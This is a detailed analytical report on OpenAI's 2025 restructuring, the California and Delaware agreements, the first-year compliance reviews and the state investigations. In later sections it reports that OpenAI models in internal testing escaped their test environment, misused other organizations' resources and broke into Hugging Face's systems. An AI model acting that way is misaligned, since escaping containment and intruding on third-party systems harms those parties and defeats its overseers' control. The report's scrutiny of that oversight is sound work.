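The lawyers wrote that the petitioners were attacking a conversion that OpenAI wasn't planning. That was accurate by 15 May but a little unfair, since OpenAI's announced plan when the petitioners wrote was to end nonprofit control. The lawyers also denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets. They wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit had transferred assets to the new for-profit arm in exchange for a stake worth their fair market value, "based on an independent valuation". They said the nonprofit's main assets since then had been its interests in that business, which it still held. On the tax exemption, they compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation,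 a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

OpenAI told Bonta that it had to restructure because many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds over its structure, and those who did invest had made changes to it a condition. Obsolete contrasted this with an earlier Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, because a round can attract more money than it needs even after some investors decline. The conditions were therefore better evidence of investor pressure than the refusals.

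Critics soon concluded that the May change was smaller than the headlines suggested. The nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that those directors would have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests. Under the old structure, the company's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The finance chief of SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view.

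### What was the charity's interest worth?

A charity may give up an asset if it receives full value in return, so a state reviewing such a deal must determine what the charity owns, what each asset is worth, and whether the price matches that value. OpenAI's nonprofit held three assets: control of the business, a small direct stake, and a right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns.

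Buyers usually pay a premium for control of a company because it lets them decide what the company does. Obsolete quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that control alone should have earned the nonprofit 20% to 40% of the PBC. OpenAI replied that no premium was due because control wasn't changing hands, and dismissed a $97.4 billion bid by a group led by Musk as irrelevant for the same reason. OpenAI could give that answer only after May. The answer is also incomplete, because the nonprofit gave up its power to manage the whole business and kept the power to choose the PBC's directors, along with a veto on safety.

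The right to profits above the caps was even harder to price. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so somebody who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. The right would be worth nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that it would then be worth $10 trillion. Ignoring the delay, the right was worth about $100 billion if the chance of that outcome was one in a hundred, but only about $1 billion if the chance was one in ten thousand. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

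The public figures also measured different things.

| Date | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | At least $30 billion | The premium for control, as estimated by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen |
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | The stake that OpenAI was reportedly considering for the nonprofit |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | The Musk group's bid |
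| April 2025 | Up to $300 billion | The petitioners' figure for the charitable assets, equal to investors' valuation of the whole of OpenAI |
| October 2025 | $130 billion, plus a warrant | The 26% stake that the nonprofit received |

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how well OpenAI does. The nonprofit's old direct stake was about 2%, according to a 2023 news report that Not For Private Gain cites. That stake would be worth about $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation implied by the October figures, so the nonprofit is far better off under the new deal if profits never reach the old caps. It is probably worse off if OpenAI is extremely successful. Obsolete used assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek to calculate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion if it built artificial general intelligence. Under the old caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone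 to the nonprofit. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant or any dilution. Most charities would sensibly trade a remote chance of trillions for $130 billion in shares, but this charity's founders had that remote case in mind when they set it up to spread the gains from artificial general intelligence.

Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, along with outside lawyers, to analyze the transaction. Jennings's three stated aims were to put the safety mission first, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to secure fair treatment for the nonprofit, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement doesn't give Moelis's method, its estimate of the nonprofit's interest or its opinion of the price.

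California's agreement gives even less reassurance about value, because Bonta never publicly vouched for the price. He had advisers too, but under the MOU he agreed not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He stated that he was relying solely on what OpenAI had told him. Lawyers often write such clauses to protect their client if the other side has misled it, so the wording doesn't prove that his staff did no checking of their own.

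Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two of the petitioners' leaders, wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the charity received fair value. Moelis may have done so for Delaware, but they are right that outsiders have no appraisal to read. Neither the states nor OpenAI appear to have published Moelis's analysis, the financial information that OpenAI gave California, the valuation by independent advisers that OpenAI had promised in December 2024, or the 2019 valuation. By November 2025 OpenAI had also not disclosed the full details of the profit caps or how many shares the warrant covered. Without those two facts, even an expert could not compare what the nonprofit gave up with what it received.

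### The final bargaining

In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this requirement. The states had begun the review with a question about assets and were now using the same charity law to make demands about a product.

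OpenAI also had bargaining power. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California and feared losing about $19 billion in funding if the restructuring failed. OpenAI told the paper it had no active plans to move, according to Outlook Business. A later Journal report, which Asianet Newsable summarized, said the company had for months presented itself as central to California's economy, and that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had called Bonta and stressed that OpenAI remained in the city.

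Altman and Bonta spoke by phone about two weeks before the deal closed. According to the Journal, Altman said that he wanted to stay in California and would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Altman posted a similar account on the day of the clearance. He appeared to be giving up a threat, but his promise to stay would have meant little to Bonta if nobody had thought OpenAI might leave.

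OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, around the time of that call. The two sides signed the MOU on 27 October, 17 days after the first notice, so they had presumably settled most of it beforehand. The next day, Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection, in which Jennings declined to oppose the recapitalization, subject to stated conditions. The Journal also reported that California had been prepared to sue and held back only after OpenAI agreed to several of the state's demands, including three weeks' notice before the nonprofit consents to major changes.

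The California agreement clearly reflects the bargaining over location. Its opening paragraphs praise OpenAI for the jobs, economic activity and tax revenue it brings to the state, and its first numbered term keeps both headquarters there. Delaware's published list of commitments has nothing similar. A San Francisco headquarters does little for a charity whose beneficiaries are all of humanity, yet Bonta, an elected official, listed it among the concessions he had won, next to safety and the protection of charitable assets. One legal argument for the term is that keeping OpenAI's assets in California keeps them within reach of the state's charity law. The promise is weak, however, because it is subject to the boards' duties and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission.

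### How much the states changed

The nonprofit ended up with more money and more power than OpenAI first proposed. Under the original plan, it would have given up control and received a stake reportedly worth $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. Instead, it kept the power to appoint the PBC's directors and received 26%, worth $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but at the October valuation the larger percentage alone was worth an extra $35 billion to $85 billion. Without the negotiating papers, nobody can say how much of that the states won. Public Citizen thought a large stake was the wrong remedy, and its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both states to reject one worth $100 billion.

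The clearest evidence of the states' influence is the difference between OpenAI's May letter and the October agreements. In May the company's lawyers told Bonta that the PBC's directors would balance the mission with other interests, as Delaware law requires, and mentioned no exception for safety. By October those directors had to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Both states made this a condition. The change came during months of private talks, after OpenAI had received favorable headlines for keeping the nonprofit in control.

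Not For Private Gain, whose organizers had opposed the restructuring, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The states did not preserve the profit caps or the nonprofit's right to govern any artificial general intelligence OpenAI builds. They also left largely the same people in charge of both the charity and the company, which was the petitioners' main complaint. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the result, San Jose Inside reported in *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

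Obsolete judged the outcome more harshly. It argued that the states could have blocked the deal but chose not to, and that OpenAI's investors got most of what they wanted. This view may underrate the risk of a lawsuit. California would have had to defend its authority over a Delaware charity, and a defeat could have left both states with no conditions at all. Threatening to sue was probably more useful to the states than suing, at least while OpenAI had a funding deadline to meet.

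That deadline has passed, but California's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts during the review. Members of the petitioners' coalition have since urged Bonta to act on what they regard as evidence that OpenAI withheld such facts, according to the Economic Security Project. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that his office had responded to their public records request by confirming that it was still investigating OpenAI.

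## OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware, and its first year

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI has 28 numbered clauses. About twenty contain OpenAI's commitments, and the rest are legal terms. Some commitments settle who controls OpenAI Group PBC, while others require OpenAI to give information to the public, the state or the chair of one board committee. Delaware attached nearly the same conditions to its Statement of No Objection a day later. Both states published their documents, so anyone can read the commitments, but it is much harder to find out whether OpenAI has kept them.

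### Who receives the information

| Recipient | What OpenAI must provide | When | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The OpenAI Charter | At all times | 4 |
| The public | A "fully public" report on the company's progress toward its mission | At least once a year | 17 |
| California's attorney general | The contract giving the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, and any material amendments | Promptly | 9 |
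| California's attorney general | Notice of material changes to that committee's authority | In advance | 11 |
| California's attorney general | Meetings with members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee | Twice a year | 18 |
| California's attorney general | Meetings with senior people from the company | Every quarter, or more often if needed | 18 |
| California's attorney general | Written notice of certain major changes | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | 19 |
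| The chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives on AI safety and security | When the board receives it | 10 |

The public receives the least information under the agreement. The yearly report is the only new information promised to everyone, since OpenAI first published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in 2018. Clause 17 goes further than Delaware's statute, which doesn't require a public report. But the clause sets no date, format or list of topics, and nobody outside OpenAI has to check the contents. OpenAI must use the reports to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", which doesn't allow for a year without progress.

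The Charter makes the unusual promise that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The group also points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. Whether the promise is binding may soon matter in practice, since Sam Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call artificial general intelligence.

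The state learns more than the public, and earlier. Four kinds of change require 21 days' notice to the attorney general: a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that removes or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include every material fact, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation, so charitable money pays for them. These terms don't let the state veto a change, but they give the attorney general three weeks to decide whether to sue.

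Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, probably sees more than the state does. He is allowed to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, but he can't vote. He isn't a director of the company, so he owes its stockholders no duty as a director. However, the agreement doesn't require him to report anything to the attorney general. The state holds its regular meetings with a different committee and with the company's executives, even though Kolter's committee is the one that can stop a release.

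### What the Class N stock controls

Under clause 2, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but that power isn't described as "sole" because other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found the removal rule in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. Stockholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can't dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

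The Foundation's ordinary shares make that vote hard to win. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to protect a director, the director's opponents need about 90% of all the other shares. If new share sales have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22%, they need about 85%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. So investors can't take over the board this way, though a director might hesitate to do something that nearly all of them would oppose.

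Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its governance guidelines or its mission, to sell itself or its main assets, to issue more Class N stock, to create other stock that can elect directors, or to amend its charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. These protections last only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and under clause 2 the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

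The Foundation could also sell its entire financial stake and still choose the board, because its Class N stock is separate from its ordinary shares. Aguilar and Catherine Bracy pointed this out in July 2026 as a warning to investors, who may soon be able to buy shares in a company whose controller must put a charitable mission ahead of the share price and might have no money at stake. Their coalition, which petitioned California in 2025 and includes TechEquity, the group Bracy runs, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose such risks in full before it goes public.

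The same arrangement should mostly reassure the charity's beneficiaries. A Foundation without shares would have no financial reason to hurry a release. It has one now because its warrant pays out only if the share price rises far enough within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed over caution. However, selling the shares would also weaken the Foundation's control. Aguilar and Bracy are right that it could sell and still appoint directors, but it would find it harder to keep them in office, because its shares are what make the two-thirds vote so difficult.

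A sale of ordinary shares by the Foundation isn't one of the four changes that require notice to California. While the company remains private, the public might not learn of a sale until the Foundation files its tax return, up to 22 months later. The Foundation will probably have to sell some of its shares because it has promised $25 billion in grants and owns little else, although OpenAI has defended having the Foundation hold both the shares and control of the company.

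The Foundation could also lose shares to the federal government. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly suggested that AI companies each give the government a 5% stake. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at its March valuation. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether its contribution would be new shares or would come from existing holders, including the Foundation.

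### Safety decisions without the stockholders

Under clause 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Usually they have a duty to balance mission and profit. The Foundation is a stockholder too, so on these issues the directors must also ignore the value of its holding.

Suppose a model has passed OpenAI's tests but some researchers still have doubts, and a month's delay would cost $1 billion in sales. The directors must ignore the lost sales, but they may ask whether a delay would help a less careful developer take the lead, because that affects whether artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. OpenAI has argued for years that it needs capital and a leading position to carry out its mission, so directors can easily present a commercial argument as one about the mission. The rule is still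 worth having, because a director who wants to release the model has to give a reason other than revenue.

Nobody has published a full definition of "safety and security". Clause 8 covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but it's less clear what else the rule covers. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly extending to lobbying, where the company's profits and the public interest may also conflict.

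The committee is part of the Foundation, not the company. Clause 11 lets it halt a model's release even when the model is within the risk limits that would normally allow its release. Clause 9 requires a contract between the Foundation and the company to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, consistent with its practice before the recapitalization. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

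The power to halt a release doesn't clearly cover harm that happens before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in internal testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", so it can probably require changes to testing too, but the text gives no example of this.

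### Delaware's version

The Delaware Department of Justice announced eight commitments, and each has a counterpart in California's agreement. The announcement covers the Foundation's control, the mission-only rule and the safety committee's powers, but leaves out the yearly public report and the regular meetings. Delaware's Statement of No Objection includes both. In a clause-by-clause comparison, Not For Private Gain matched 18 of OpenAI's 20 main commitments to California with numbered paragraphs in Delaware's statement. The other two, on the location of the headquarters and the charitable assets held in California, concern only that state.

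One difference in wording became important later. Delaware announced that within a year the Foundation's board would have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who didn't also sit on the company's board. California's clause 14 instead requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. (NFP is the agreement's abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

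### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement

Under clause 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides consented to its jurisdiction. California therefore avoids part of the dispute it would otherwise face over its authority to police a Delaware charity. The agreement has no expiry date, and under clause 27 it ends only if both parties agree in writing, so neither OpenAI nor a future attorney general can end it alone.

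The agreement lists no penalties, so if OpenAI breaks a promise, the state has to go to court and ask for a remedy. For some promises that would be simple, because a judge can order a company to publish a report or hand over a contract. A rule about what directors may consider is much harder to enforce. To prove a breach of clause 8, the state would need evidence of the directors' reasons, and the agreement doesn't require them to record any. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to demand written records, made at the time, of the safety committee's decisions.

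The agreement is between California's attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group isn't a party, though it has to publish the yearly report and send its executives to the meetings. California would presumably have to act through the Foundation, which controls the company. The two are closely connected, and the person who signed for the Foundation, Renny Hwang, was a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's for-profit companies.

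California can also put pressure on OpenAI less directly, because its promise not to object depended on the accuracy of the information OpenAI gave it. In May 2026 the petitioners' coalition, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the deal and commission an independent valuation of the charity's assets. But if Bonta concluded that OpenAI had withheld something important, he would be objecting long after the transaction closed, and investors have since agreed to put in another $122 billion. A court seems more likely to award the charity something extra than to undo the deal.

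Bonta kept all his other powers, and in November 2026 he used them to sue the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, according to the title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He is asking for civil penalties, which the agreement doesn't provide.

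### Twenty commitments after eleven months

Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments in September 2026, using public evidence. Its verdicts were as follows.

| Verdict | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's control; an unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the safety committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the Foundation's approval rights; the safety committee's place in the Foundation; its chair's access; meetings with the states; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
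| Partially compliant | 1 | Protection of teenagers and others |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the yearly public report |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |

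The group could confirm only five of the promises, a quarter of the total, and four of those required OpenAI mainly to leave things as they were. It confirmed the fifth, the power to halt releases, through Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested two delays to models, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company hadn't pushed back.

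His testimony is some evidence against the common criticism that the nonprofit doesn't really control the business, because two delays show that the committee does intervene. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, maintained that the nonprofit "remains in control". Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so they can't judge whether it was overruling the company or asking for a little more time to complete paperwork.

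To protect teenagers, OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for them in August 2026. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June 2026, alleging that its protections were inadequate. The agreement requires only that OpenAI "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, so the company could keep that promise and still lose the Florida case.

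### The yearly public report

By September 2026 OpenAI Group had not published the report that clause 17 requires, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The clause's phrase "at least annually" most naturally means that the first report was due by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization closed, which would make it more than a month late. OpenAI could argue that the clause sets no date and that a report on its first full calendar year would comply. It doesn't seem to have publicly explained why it hasn't published one.

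The clause requires the company itself to account for its progress toward the mission. OpenAI publishes a good deal about its work, including safety reports on its models and news of the Foundation's grants, but news of a Foundation grant doesn't account for the company's own progress.

Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the first report. Among other things, it asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee has used its powers, what staff and money the committee has, and what OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets, and to answer the first it would only have to publish some contract language.

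### Two boards with nine members in common

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its own board only. The Foundation then had eleven directors, all of whom except Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board.

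The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The publisher appears to be the coalition EyesOnOpenAI, since the review describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own and quotes a line that closely matches the coalition's summary of its letter that month. The Report Card accuses OpenAI of making the appointment "at the last minute" and suggests that it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. "At the last minute" is a little harsh, because the deadline was still seven weeks away. The timing does suggest that the incident affected the choice, but a board under pressure over safety might well have good reasons to look for a safety expert too.

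Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's announced condition but fits California's wording less well. He wasn't a director when the parties signed, and if "current" means the directors of October 2025, one of them should have left the company's board by late October 2026 while staying on the Foundation's. None of them had done so. Both sides probably intended the looser reading, and the Report Card accepts it, but the stricter one would have reduced the number of directors on both boards, which has instead risen since the parties signed.

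The overlap between the boards weakens the Foundation's most important power, which is to dismiss the company's directors, because nine of the eleven people who would make that decision are also company directors. OpenAI defends the overlap by saying that the company and the Foundation have the same mission. The agreement also requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. The training can teach directors which duty applies in a given meeting, but it does little to help them decide whether a company strategy they approved is bad for humanity.

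There is also a dispute about which directors are independent. Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but leaves that decision to the company's board. Altman is the only one of the nine who works for OpenAI as an employee or manager. Not For Private Gain identified business ties for five others:

- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
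- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a large customer through its Poe service.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products.

Eight of the board's nine members are independent if it counts all five directors with such ties, and only three are if it doesn't. OpenAI has counted Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent, and many companies would treat an ordinary customer relationship the same way. The stricter test makes more sense at OpenAI because these directors also have to decide whether to withhold products that their own companies use.

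### Staff for the safety committee

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain named five indicators for judging OpenAI's first year: how directors on both boards managed their divided loyalties, whether the Foundation appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise, whether it found an independent chief executive, whether the safety committee received enough resources, and whether OpenAI told the public more. Christiano's appointment meets the indicator for a new director. OpenAI has published nothing that would show how directors managed their divided loyalties. By September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

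OpenAI has made little progress on openness. The group had asked for the terms of the warrant, the 2024 resolution on the safety committee's authority, and an explanation of how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to help a rival. Ten months later it was still asking for the resolution and the explanation. The Foundation's tax return for 2025 has since stated a value for its rights to more shares, but not the terms of the warrant.

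The Foundation has been much quicker to hire people to give money away than to hire people to help its directors oversee the company. In March 2026 OpenAI announced plans for programs in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community work. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science funder, leads life sciences. The few part-time directors who have to oversee a company with thousands of employees apparently have no staff of their own.

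Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, gave OpenAI's view of this division of labor at the Musk trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this leaves out the nonprofit's oversight role. The lawyer had asked only about research, so Taylor's answer doesn't prove that he has forgotten the committee. But he did describe ensuring safety as the company's job, even though the agreement gives the nonprofit the final say on it.

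The Report Card goes further and wrongly claims that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. Under clause 13, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the people, technology and services the Foundation reasonably requests, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree. If the Foundation never asks for safety staff, the company doesn't breach the clause by not providing them. The complaint would then be against the Foundation's directors, who have a duty of care under clause 5 and could get as much help as they reasonably needed.

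The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and of dissolving four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The charge about the mission rests on the wording of a tax form, which didn't change the charity's legal purpose, and Not For Private Gain marked OpenAI as compliant on that point. The loss of the teams is more worrying because a part-time committee depends heavily on the company's own experts for information, although the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the Report Card.

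Not For Private Gain based its doubts about the mission-only rule mainly on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, three days after its AI agents crashed an internal server. Resuming so soon looks like a poor decision, but clause 8 restricts only the reasons for a decision, so careless directors who thought only of the mission would still comply. Showing a breach would require evidence that the company kept testing for commercial reasons.

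The group's criticism of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, is easier to confirm. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the split between the Foundation and the company or the committee's power to stop a release that the risk limits would allow.

OpenAI responded to the incident in August 2026 with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which promised to improve the monitoring and security of its models. The company also kept some work on its Astra models on hold until the new protections were ready, and said it would update the framework. It said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, but hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

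### What the states know and the public doesn't

In the first year, California should have had at least two meetings with the Foundation's committee and four with the company's executives. The public doesn't know whether these meetings took place or whether any written notices were sent. Not For Private Gain knew of no event that would have required a notice, but the agreement doesn't require either side to publish notices, so the absence of news isn't good evidence that none was sent. California should also have a copy of the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right, but outsiders don't have one.

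Executives may speak more frankly to officials in private, and publishing a discussion of how a model escaped its test environment could help attackers. These are reasonable arguments for privacy, but they don't apply to a list of meeting dates or a statement that the company has delivered a contract.

The meetings evidently didn't give California everything it needed. On 29 September 2026 Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of his inquiry into incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Clause 18 entitles his office to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but doesn't list documents the company must hand over or require anyone to answer under oath.

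In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision reflects well on OpenAI, which described it as its own choice, but it is hard to interpret. If the committee demanded the delay, that would be the best evidence so far that the Foundation's control works. A decision made by managers alone would show that they can be cautious, but not whether the Foundation can control the company.

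OpenAI has since let outside researchers see more of its work than the agreement requires. In November 2026 it announced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. The pilot is voluntary, whereas the meetings with California are part of an agreement that OpenAI can't end by itself. But the pilot has rules for publishing findings, while neither OpenAI nor the states have released even the dates of their meetings.

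## The Hugging Face incident: state subpoenas and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The incident was the first hard test of state oversight since OpenAI's recapitalization, which had closed less than nine months earlier. Fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a joint letter. Alabama, California and Delaware served subpoenas, and on 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

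### How the states found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, according to the attorneys general's joint letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The FBI was apparently the first public authority to hear of it. The California Attorney General's complaint notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI therefore could not have told the states about the intrusion while it was happening.

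Under its MOU with California, OpenAI could have told the state about the incident between discovering it and 21 July. The MOU requires written notice of certain corporate changes but not of a security breach, so the only other channel it provided was the regular meetings with OpenAI's executives. Nothing public shows that OpenAI reported the incident at one. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Politico in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He may have meant that OpenAI warned his office before the announcement, or only that his staff started work after reading it.

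The state was even less likely to learn of the warning signs through the MOU. California alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed evidence that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The agreement doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report near misses, and OpenAI couldn't have reported evidence it hadn't noticed. The subject might have come up at a quarterly meeting, but only if a state lawyer had known to ask how securely OpenAI tested its models.

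States outside the agreement relied on published accounts. The 15 attorneys general attributed their account to "public reporting" and linked to Reuters, the BBC, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's blog. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, incorrectly says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. The letter Sunday signed calls that model unreleased.

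### A letter and three subpoenas

The joint letter of 3 August, which California and Delaware didn't sign, listed eleven kinds of material that OpenAI had to preserve, including records of earlier intrusions and of employees' complaints about testing. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop the tests in which it prompts models to attempt advanced hacking.

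A letter like this has some legal effect, because a company that destroys evidence after receiving one risks penalties in any later lawsuit. But the attorneys general couldn't stop the tests without a court order. Stopping them would also have had a drawback, since developers use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. The attorneys general partly allowed for this by saying the tests could resume once OpenAI showed it could keep them under control.

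Alabama went further on 24 August by ordering OpenAI to hand over documents. The state Attorney General's Office issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* under Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The subpoena contains 16 requests and requires OpenAI to answer each one in writing, list anything it withholds as legally privileged, and attach an affidavit of compliance. Like the joint letter, it cites only published sources.

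Three weeks after its attorney general signed a letter asking OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, Alabama told the company to identify every employee, officer and agent who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Investigators would want to interview those people, but the request fits awkwardly with the letter because OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics to answer it.

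The definition of "OpenAI" in Alabama's subpoena lists the charity twice, under its old and new names, but doesn't name OpenAI Group PBC. The subpoena still covers the company because the definition includes every corporate affiliate. The state's lawyers were apparently still working from the old corporate structure ten months after the recapitalization.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He dates the subpoena to 30 September in the complaint. California served it five weeks after Alabama served its own, even though California had an agreement with OpenAI and regular meetings with its executives, and Alabama had neither. The agreement may explain part of the delay, since a state that can ask questions in private has less reason to begin with a subpoena.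 Bonta also refers to "subpoenas" in the complaint, so his office had evidently served at least one more.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) made Delaware's subpoena public on 2 November. Attorney General Kathy Jennings has the clearest charity authority of any state official involved. It is unclear whether she acted under that authority, under the conditions she attached to the recapitalization, or under ordinary consumer law. If she used her charity powers, hers would be the only known response to the incident that depends on OpenAI's legal form.

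| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Several states | Subpoena about the safety of ChatGPT's users | Apparently consumer protection |
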